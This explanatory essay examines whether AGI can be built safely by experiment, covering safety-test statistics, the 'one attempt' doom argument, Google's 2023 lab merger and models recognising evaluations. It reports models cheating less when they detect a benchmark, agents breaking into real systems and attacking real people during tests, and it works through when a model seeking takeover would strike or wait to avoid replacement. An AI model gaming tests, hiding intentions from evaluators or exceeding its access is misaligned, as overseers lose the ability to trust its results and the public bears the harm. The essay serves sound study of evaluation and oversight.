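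CASP14 also provides little evidence about stopping. If AlphaFold 2 had failed, nobody would have been hurt and the team could have entered again in 2022.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

CASP measured how well a system does something useful, but a safety test often has to measure how rarely a system does something harmful, which can take a very large number of trials.

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

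*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A failure rate of 0.1% can mean many failures when a model has many users. The Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gave this as a monthly figure. If each user made one request a month of the kind tested, a model that had passed 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail up to a million times a month.

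| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures per billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The top two rows are the sizes of real test sets. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520, and the largest of the eight sets Kaur examined has 2,100. A model that fails once in every 1,000 requests would have a 59% chance of getting through AdvBench without failing. Checking all the answers in the bottom row would take one person about 25 years of full-time work, at one answer a minute. A lab would therefore use software to grade the answers, and would have to find out how often the software was wrong.

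These figures are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. But they depend on assumptions that may make the tests look better than they are.

The trials have to be independent. Testers often write a few templates and produce many versions of each, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. With 25 versions of each template and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a template, 3,000 trials are equivalent to only about 880 independent ones. As a rough estimate, that raises the limit from 1 million failures to 3.4 million.

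A model can also answer the same request differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of trials even at the setting meant to make answers least random. Testers who tried each prompt only once or a few times greatly underestimated the risk.

The count also depends on what the tester regards as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with published weights, with Google's Gemma. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while Gemma almost never did. But Gemma gave answers that were not refusals much more often, at a rate of 14.1%. Testers would report different failure rates for the same models depending on whether they object only to harmful text, to anything other than a refusal, or also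 to gibberish.

Above all, the tests must resemble real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety tests with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a standard measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 when compared with one another but only 0.057 when compared with the real requests. If a model fails mainly on requests that the test leaves out, even a test with no failures puts no upper limit on its failure rate in use. As Kaur noted, the real requests came from ordinary users, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers send. But attackers rephrase a question until something works, so even an accurate average failure rate could be a poor guide to how easily they will succeed.

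Labs can get better evidence by using stronger attacks as well as by running more trials. In Kaur's example, a team of skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, so an acceptable model is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to survive their attack. An ordinary test might need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. These numbers are illustrative, and a lab would have to measure its own by trying the attack on a model it knows to be dangerous, much as a chemist checks that a test for arsenic works on a sample containing arsenic. Kaur found that labs often build such models but almost never report how well their attacks work on them.

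Even a very large test would not be enough for the rarest harms. Kaur calculates that 100,000 trials without a failure can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the failure rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The developer would need another kind of evidence, and this is where Hassabis's demand for understanding makes most sense. If researchers knew why a model refused to help with a virus, they might not have to wait for a failure that occurs once in a million requests.

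### Why safety has no answer key

Hassabis told Manyika that DeepMind looks for scientific problems to solve with AI that have a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Protein structure prediction had all three. An average protein could in principle fold into about 10^300 shapes, biologists had worked out about 150,000 real structures, and AlphaFold 2's error could be measured objectively by how far it placed atoms from their true positions.

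Comparing predictions with experimental results can also show when the work is nearly finished. Accuracy on single proteins improved slightly between the 2020 and 2022 contests and hardly at all by 2024, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. The best predictions were probably about as close to the experimental shapes as the errors in the experiments allowed.

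The question "Is this system safe?" has no single answer, because it depends on who is using the system, what tools it has, which harms count and how much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits. Some harms may take years to appear. A safety claim is also a claim that something won't happen, so no number of successes can prove it, though one failure can disprove it.

In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026), Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues tried using AI to help turn broad, disputed ideas into something researchers can measure, a step they said researchers often skip. In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues recommended learning from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things like trust and prejudice without a physical object to compare their results with.

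Weidinger and colleagues show how this might work for misinformation. A tester can check a model's statements against the facts, but needs experiments with people to learn whether anyone believes the false statements, and a study of the wider world to learn how those statements spread. Each of these questions is easier to answer well than "is this model safe?", though someone still has to decide how much each one matters.

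Other fields have improved safety without a single right answer to what it means. In the car industry, safety experts first concentrated on bad drivers, then on protecting passengers in a crash, and later, in Europe, on protecting pedestrians and cyclists as well. The US road-safety agency estimated that vehicle safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, which is strong evidence that safety can be measured. But regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, which were frequent and usually separate from one another, and AGI may not allow that kind of learning.

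### How far measurement has come

AI evaluation still falls well short of the standard that Hassabis's argument needs. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) from leading research conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from luck. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most of the articles defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness".

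The review covered academic work up to 2024. AI companies may have better private tests, but this is hard to judge because their published documents leave out the counts.

Outside testing has improved more quickly. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind AI evaluations, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). According to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026), the pilot used a cryptographically secure environment to protect both the evaluator's confidential questions and the developer's weights. This is the closest that AI testing has come to CASP's blind design. But the pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that was well behind the frontier by then, and keeping the questions secret can't make up for a poor definition of safety.

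CASP could compare predictions with real protein shapes from the start, but its organisers didn't introduce the GDT-TS score until the third contest, four years later. Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, and evaluators have not yet agreed on what a safety score should measure.

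## Can AGI be built safely by experiment at all?

Hassabis's argument depends on researchers learning enough from experiments before a failure does irreparable damage, so better safety scores alone would not establish it. Some critics think researchers will get only one attempt at the most important experiment. Others point out that AI models can often recognise a test, that the public finds faults no laboratory would, and that scientists have not always been careful.

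### An experiment with one attempt

Scientists learn from failed experiments. A chemist whose mixture explodes behind a screen can change it and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that nobody can work this way on an AI system strong enough to defeat its makers. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". In 2025 he and Soares published a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI put longer answers to readers' questions online.

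Readers quoted one of those answers at length while debating *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a response to the book by a researcher in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Up to some point, an AI system can't kill everyone or stop people from changing it. Researchers can survive its failures and learn from them.
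2. After that point, the system would succeed if it tried.
3. Researchers have to make the system safe before the point, and it has to stay safe afterwards.
4. No earlier test can fully reproduce the later conditions, because a system that has no real chance of taking over has little reason to try.
5. Researchers must therefore rely on a theory of how the system's mind works and how it will change as it grows more capable.
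6. Theories about complicated systems often fail the first time people use them in new conditions. Engineers normally correct the theory, but here nobody would be left to do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country after testing him as mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat Bob up if he misbehaves, so his good behavior there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

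The argument doesn't depend on an AI system making itself vastly more intelligent overnight, because even if progress were slow, some system would be the first that could defeat humanity. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, points out that the book's fictional disaster involves systems that can't improve themselves much.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think early experiments have some value. Engineers can't test a space probe where it will have to work, but they sometimes succeed on the first attempt because they understand the physics so well. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have nothing like that understanding. Their view is surprisingly close to Hassabis's in 2022, when he wanted mathematicians to prove things about systems near AGI before anyone went further. Their argument is a stronger objection to his later proposals, which rely on tests.

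The alignment researcher replies that a long series of models will come between today's and one that could take over. Models will do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then a manager's, and their failures will grow with their responsibilities. A model with bad intentions would have to hide them perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. If things go wrong, the researcher expects the reason to be that people "had many shots and missed them all".

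This is persuasive if models change gradually. One critic in the discussion noted that methods that work at small scale often fail at a larger one, and the researcher answered that people would see the deterioration as it happened. The researcher also conceded that today's evidence might not carry over if AGI needed a completely different approach, but thought AGI would then be further away. That is less reassuring given that Hassabis thinks today's systems lack continual learning and still expects AGI within a few years. A system that keeps learning after its release may change from the version that people tested.

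The reply also depends on badly aligned models revealing themselves. Suppose a model wants to take over, has a 10% chance of succeeding today and would have a 60% chance in a year. If there is a 90% chance that its developer will replace it first, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to try now. The attempt will probably fail and give everyone a warning. If the chance of replacement is only 50%, waiting gives it a 30% chance, so it does better to behave well for a year. It might also wait if it expected its successors to share its goals and was content for one of them to take over. Warnings are therefore least likely to come from the most dangerous kind of system, one that is patient and can judge its own chances.

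There have been many warnings so far. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This was the kind of large, visible and survivable failure that the alignment researcher predicts. Developers have acted on some failures. For example, OpenAI paused its internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. But in September the company said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, 2026).

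One commenter wanted developers to get failures in today's AI systems, such as lying or deleting people's code, close to zero before building anything stronger. Another worried that researchers would treat a falling failure rate as progress even if they had only trained away the visible signs of a problem. Hassabis's demand for understanding addresses that worry, because a researcher who knows why a failure happened can check whether the cause is gone.

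Other critics reject the book's case more completely. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that nobody can test it, though their own work has been accused of helping to destroy the world. A review in Lawfare found the central thesis unproven because it rests on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

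Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can take the final test in advance, but that doesn't mean the system will probably fail it. As one participant in the debate said, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But Hassabis says AGI may be the most transformative technology in history, and with such a technology even a modest chance of unrecoverable failure is a serious risk. Experiments on weaker systems can reduce that chance, but nobody yet knows by how much.

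### Models that recognise a test

AI models can react to the experiment itself. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The organisers of CASP only had to hide the answers from the competitors, because a protein folds the same way whether or not anyone is scoring a prediction of its shape.

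Other developers' models do this too. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how a model behaves, and several experiments suggest that it does for some models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line to the prompt, explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cut the rate to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice called these results very tentative and had chosen the change in wording that seemed most revealing, so the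 size of the drop may not be typical.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a more direct experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers weakened internal activity patterns associated with fake or suspicious material, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour apparently depended on detecting that the situation was artificial, although those patterns may also have other functions.

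Anthropic has also examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits. An automated judge found that in 43% of transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the company gave almost no indication of whether those choices became better or worse.

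Safety tests can make AI models look more dangerous than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but explaining the test's purpose changed its results a great deal. A false explanation shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

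Models can also mistake reality for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that such people were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

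Researchers can make their tests more realistic, but *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* explains why this may never be enough. A safety test has to be safe, so testers can give a model a fake bank account or a fake power station, whereas a model doing useful work needs some real power, and so some ability to do harm. A sufficiently capable model could look for that difference. It would only need to identify a few real situations in which misbehaving would work, not every test. Testers also can't easily measure how well a model identifies those situations, because a simulated release is still a test.

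Safety tests provide weaker statistical evidence when a model can recognise them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Then 3,000 trials without a failure provide only as much evidence as 300 trials it doesn't recognise, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%.

One solution would be a model that behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the document that describes how it should act, as cheema notes. But someone still has to compare the model's behavior in both settings to find out whether training has achieved this.

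*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes testing a new model on real conversations from a recent release, after removing details that identify the users. This test should be harder to tell from ordinary use. But the method works only if a company has already released an earlier model, and people may ask a stronger model for things they never asked the old one. OpenAI acknowledges that the method is also hard for outsiders to check, because companies usually can't share private conversations.

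Hassabis's proposal for outside testing has the same problem. In July 2026 he suggested that labs share frontier models with an independent body up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus welcomed the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, but a reader replied that companies would train their models to detect any test whose format they knew in advance. A model could still detect a held-out test, even though its developer had not seen the questions.

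Bad test results are useful even if the model recognised the test. A model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus has shown that it can. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise advise testers to take misbehaviour seriously even when a model has reasoned that the scenario is not real. Good results deserve less trust when the model may have recognised the test, but a developer needs good results before it can call a system safe.

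### Release as the experiment

If models behave differently in the laboratory, developers could learn more by releasing them. OpenAI has long made this case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that a gradual transition to AGI would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening and adapt. OpenAI's later experience partly supports this. The company built tests from the failures it had seen in its long-task model, and found that improving the model on those tests made it behave more safely in real use. But the model's first users were OpenAI's own staff, so some of this learning happened without public use.

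Hassabis accepts much of the argument. In his 2026 interview with Abram for Huge Conversations, he said that developers can't fully understand their systems until they are "stress-tested by millions of people", however good their own testing is. He extended the idea from software to society in May when, according to Axios, he described the coming wave of AI agents as a stress test for the far more powerful systems that would follow.

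This belief is hard to reconcile with the ideal path he had just described to Abram. If full understanding takes millions of users, the scientists in his CERN-like effort could not have reached it in a closed laboratory, even with an extra twenty years.

He could reply that millions of users can show what a system does in situations nobody thought to test, but not why it does it, which a laboratory experiment might. A careful developer would want both kinds of understanding, starting with the laboratory. Similarly, regulators don't let a drug company skip trials on the grounds that its customers will find the problems, but doctors still watch for rare side effects once the drug is on sale.

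The order no longer holds when the lab doesn't wait for the results. The public is perhaps three to six months behind the labs, so by the time millions of people are stress-testing a model, its developer is already working with a stronger one.

Public use is also a poor experiment in some respects. It usually has no comparison group, and the company learns mainly about faults that somebody notices. If a model does something harmful once in a million requests, there is a 95% chance that it will happen at least once in 3 million requests. If users report only one such case in a hundred, the company needs 300 million requests to have the same chance of hearing about it. A chatbot with a billion users can reach that number quickly, which is an advantage over any laboratory. But a model that misleads people won't prompt many complaints, and neither will a harm that takes years to appear.

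Releasing an early chatbot to learn how people would use it was a reasonable risk, because most of its mistakes were small and reversible. But nobody should release a model to find out whether it can help someone start an epidemic.

Building AGI by experiment also raises the question of whether the public has agreed to take part. Researchers who experiment on people normally have to explain the purpose and risks and let them withdraw. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this changed the mood of their own posts. It relied on its general data policy for consent. The journal that published the results in 2014 later issued a statement of concern about whether the users had given informed consent and could have opted out.

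Chatbot users know more than those Facebook users did. They choose to open the app, and the companies warn them that it makes mistakes, so it is fair to say they have accepted wrong dates and bad poems. Few of them know which dangers the developer is still looking for. People who never use the product haven't agreed to anything, but a cyberattack or a virus that it helped to create could still harm them. Hassabis complained in the interview TIME published in 2023 that the public were the guinea pigs, but three years later he described their participation as necessary.

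### Scientists are not always careful

Hassabis contrasts the scientist with the reckless Silicon Valley engineer. The early American nuclear programme had some of the best scientists in the world, and they could be very careful. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. A colleague pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. Before each move, Fermi calculated how far the neutron count would rise, and he continued only when the measurements matched his prediction. This is very close to what Hassabis means by understanding each step. But the team ran the experiment under the stands of a football field in a large city, and Arthur Compton, who ran the project, had not asked the university's president for permission.

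Louis Slotin was much less careful. In May 1946, at the Los Alamos laboratory, he was showing colleagues how to bring a plutonium core close to a chain reaction by lowering a beryllium shell over it to reflect neutrons back into it. He held the shell open with a screwdriver instead of the proper spacers. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and Slotin died of radiation sickness nine days later. An accident with the same core had fatally injured another physicist, Harry Daghlian, nine months before. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand and moved the operators to a safe distance only after Slotin's accident.

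Slotin was an expert and knew the theory. He had also done the experiment many times without being hurt, which may have contributed to the accident. Fermi also had more time to react. Some of the neutrons in his reactor appeared seconds late, so its power rose slowly enough for someone to push a rod back in, while Slotin's core reacted faster than he could move his hand. When a failure is over before anyone can respond, care during the experiment is of little use, and the scientists need to have arranged distance or a strong container in advance.

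AI researchers have had trouble containing their experiments. In 2026, AISI, a government AI safety research body, gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking ability, and the agents took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened limits on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

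Anthropic had a simpler problem, a configuration error that connected its models to the internet in four tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they broke into real systems. These were hardly controlled experiments, since the experimenters didn't know the models were online. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth, which dated from January. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

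Both organisations published what had gone wrong, and this is the best defence of scientific culture. The defence holds even if some scientists are imprudent, provided other people can find their mistakes, so it is only as strong as the rules on publication and outside testing.

Even careful experimenters need a theory to know what to be careful about, and researchers have argued for years about whether machine learning has one. In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award speech at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He said alchemists had made real advances in metalwork, dyes and glass while believing things that were false. One of his examples from machine learning was batch normalisation, a popular technique that makes neural networks easier to train. The following year, a team at MIT found that the inventors' explanation for why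 it worked was largely wrong, even though the technique itself did work.

Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but not for systems that people rely on in health care. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, replied that engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them, such as the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. Yudkowsky and Soares side with Rahimi, and titled the eleventh chapter of their book "An Alchemy, Not a Science".

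LeCun was right about the history. Steam boilers also exploded throughout the nineteenth century, killing thousands of people. Engineers were able to study the wreckage and build better boilers because the explosions happened one at a time. Hassabis wants the theory worked out before the last steps to AGI, so the history of the steam engine does little to support his case.

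## Why did Google merge Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023?

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis thought it would give the lab the money, computers and time it needed to work out the theory of AGI before building it. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Hassabis told his staff that they needed to work faster.

### What DeepMind wanted from Google

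Hassabis was not keen to join Google, according to *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*. But money was getting tight, the early investor Peter Thiel had stopped investing more, and Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising. Facebook offered a higher price, but he turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk also made an offer, but Google could more credibly promise enough computing power.

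Hassabis knew he was selling DeepMind to Google for a low price. He said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) that he cared more about the mission than the money and thought Google would speed up progress towards AGI.

DeepMind's founders also wanted freedom to choose their research, a ban on military use and an ethics board.

The research freedom lasted longest. In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (Patel, 2023), an episode of The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, Hassabis said that under the sale agreement DeepMind would pursue general AI and use AI for scientific discovery. When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, DeepMind became an Alphabet company separate from Google. Unlike most such companies, it did not have to build its own business. DeepMind developed AlphaGo and AlphaFold under this arrangement.

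The ethics board had problems early on. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, came to a meeting about DeepMind's safety at Musk's company SpaceX and heard the lab's plans. Both men then backed OpenAI, which started in December 2015. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. By 2021, the plan was for a board made up mostly of Google executives to review DeepMind's work (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Such a board can advise Google but is badly placed to restrain it.

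TIME reported that DeepMind's leaders got Google to promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. The company still sold cloud computing and AI tools to governments, and in May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts.

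On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the list. Hassabis and Manyika signed the blog post explaining the change, which argued that democracies should lead AI development. That spring Hassabis told Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. By December 2025 the Pentagon was offering Gemini to its staff on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. Hassabis may be right about the world, but a ban that ends when the world gets more dangerous gives little protection, because that is when armies most want the technology.

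### The failed attempt to leave

Hassabis and Suleyman spent years trying to get DeepMind out of Google's control. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, reports that they persuaded Hoffman, despite his part in OpenAI, to pledge $1 billion towards making the lab independent, and that lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years.

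DeepMind's founders had held talks with Alphabet about gaining more independence. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story in 2021, reported that the founders believed a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021.

Google had more bargaining power because it funded DeepMind. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, or roughly $600 million, according to its accounts. At that rate Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about 20 months, and an independent DeepMind would also have had to buy its own computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that a lab outside a big technology company can raise enough money, but both raised it from investors who expected products.

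After the talks collapsed, DeepMind remained a subsidiary that Alphabet could reorganise whenever it chose. The founders had asked for a structure that would withstand commercial pressure, which came 19 months after the talks ended.

### Two labs and their unreleased chatbots

| | DeepMind | Google Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Main base | London | Mountain View, California |
| Place in the company | Separate Alphabet company | Team within Google Research |
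| Best-known work | AlphaGo, AlphaFold, the speech generator WaveNet | The transformer, TensorFlow, word2vec (a way of turning words into numbers) |
| Language models by late 2022 | Gopher, Chinchilla, Sparrow | LaMDA, PaLM |

Google Brain and DeepMind would together form a lab of about 2,000 people. They had collaborated on some projects but had also become rivals, as The Next Web noted when they merged.

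DeepMind's leaders tended to choose a goal and build a team around it. Hassabis told Patel that he imagines a perfect end state, then works backwards to the steps that make it most likely, as a chess player plans a checkmate. He had brought the idea of a "strike team" from video-game development, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). Hassabis said Google's tradition was to "let many flowers bloom". Brain's researchers also worked more closely with Google's product teams, although DeepMind had a group that did this too. One of its projects cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by nearly 30%.

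DeepMind's taste for elegant science hurt its progress on language models. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as engineering, all brute force and no intelligence. The reviewer of his book thinks that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much a language model improves when developers simply make it bigger and train it on more text, and that it fell behind for a while as a result.

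Google had caught up in language models by 2022, at least in research. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion. Google had also built LaMDA for conversation, and from August 2022 it let a limited number of people try a restricted version in a demonstration app.

Sparrow was DeepMind's closest equivalent to ChatGPT. It answered questions, looked up evidence on the web and was trained to follow a set of rules, such as not pretending to be human. DeepMind described it publicly in September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT was released. When testers tried to make Sparrow break its rules, they succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind reported that figure and did not release the chatbot to the public, which roughly fits the scientific method Hassabis advocates.

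Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had language models of similar ability at this time. Mallaby said in an interview summarised by Rosa Del Mar (2026) that DeepMind and Anthropic were reluctant to release theirs because chatbots produced offensive text and fluently stated falsehoods. OpenAI was less reluctant, which its rivals thought opportunistic and unfair.

Google also had business reasons to wait. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees in December 2022 that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up, CNBC reported. Google earned $162 billion from search and related advertising in 2022, or 57% of Alphabet's revenue, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives users less reason to click on links and advertisements. Until ChatGPT came out, caution did little harm to Google's business, so it is hard to tell how much of its restraint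 was principle. After that, caution conflicted with Google's commercial interests.

### From "code red" to the merger

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai moved teams off their existing work to build AI prototypes and products, many of them for a conference in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned to work on*. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reported that Pichai also brought back the two founders, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, to discuss strategy with executives.

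On 20 January 2023 the *Times* reported on a slide presentation in which Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The slides also included a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when it released AI, and a fast track for the reviews that check whether a product is fair and ethical. This is unusually direct evidence that Google was changing its standard for releasing AI because a competitor's product, ChatGPT, had changed the market. Google had learned nothing new from ChatGPT about whether its own models were safe, since its researchers already knew their faults.

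Pichai announced Google's chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. It ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and Google gave it first to trusted testers. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a version of its search engine Bing built on OpenAI's technology.

Google's advertisement for Bard showed the chatbot suggesting what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, shortly before Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, which cut the company's value by about $100 billion, some 200 times what Google had paid for DeepMind.

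Google had chosen the example itself and could have caught the error by checking an encyclopaedia for a few minutes. But the mistake alone probably does not explain the fall. Microsoft's presentation also misstated companies' financial results, and investors hardly reacted when people noticed the following week. Investors seem to have been worried that Google was behind. More checking would have avoided the embarrassment, but it would also have taken time that investors did not want to give Google's managers.

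Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. That month The Information reported that Brain and DeepMind were already working together on a secret project called Gemini, according to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind Pichai is putting all his chips on one card*. The merger on 20 April made that collaboration formal.

### What Pichai and Hassabis announced

Pichai told employees that AI was progressing faster than ever and that one focused team, backed by Google's computers, would "significantly accelerate our progress". According to Google's published summary of his note, he said the new unit would help the company build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

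In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that the merger would bring the benefits of AI sooner. He wrote that building general AI safely meant solving some of the hardest problems in science and engineering, and that to do so they needed to work with "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution". He also wanted simpler decision-making.

This reasoning is strange, because hard scientific problems are usually a reason to allow more time, and Hassabis had said in 2022 that the hardest ones might require the whole field to stop. Speed could still help with safety if researchers solved the safety problems sooner, but he was talking about all of the lab's work, including its products.

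Neither man mentioned OpenAI, Microsoft or ChatGPT. They also did not explain how merging the two labs would make AI safer, and they did not announce a new kind of safety test or give anyone the power to stop a release.

| Person | Role after the merger | Reported to |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Pichai |
| Jeff Dean | Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research | Pichai |
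| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Head of research and of a new Scientific Board | Hassabis |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Research leader, from Brain | Kavukcuoglu |
| Eli Collins | Vice president of product | Hassabis |
| James Manyika | Head of what remained of Google Research | Pichai |

The Scientific Board, whose members came from inside the company, was to oversee the unit's research progress and direction. It was a way of choosing projects, unlike the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had wanted in 2014. Dean's first job was to lead work on a series of powerful models, later called Gemini, that could handle images and other kinds of data as well as text.

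Pichai left Google's research on responsible AI with Manyika, outside the new unit. The unit had DeepMind's own safety researchers, but Google's most capable models and much of its work on using AI responsibly were now under different managers. In April 2024 Pichai moved the responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where researchers build the models. He would probably have done this at the start if the merger had been designed mainly around safety.

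### Hassabis's explanation

In the *Decoder* interview, released on 10 July 2023, Patel put it to Hassabis that ChatGPT had come out, Microsoft had used it to threaten Google's search engine, and Google had reacted by merging its labs. Hassabis replied that the order of events was correct but the link between them was "more indirect".

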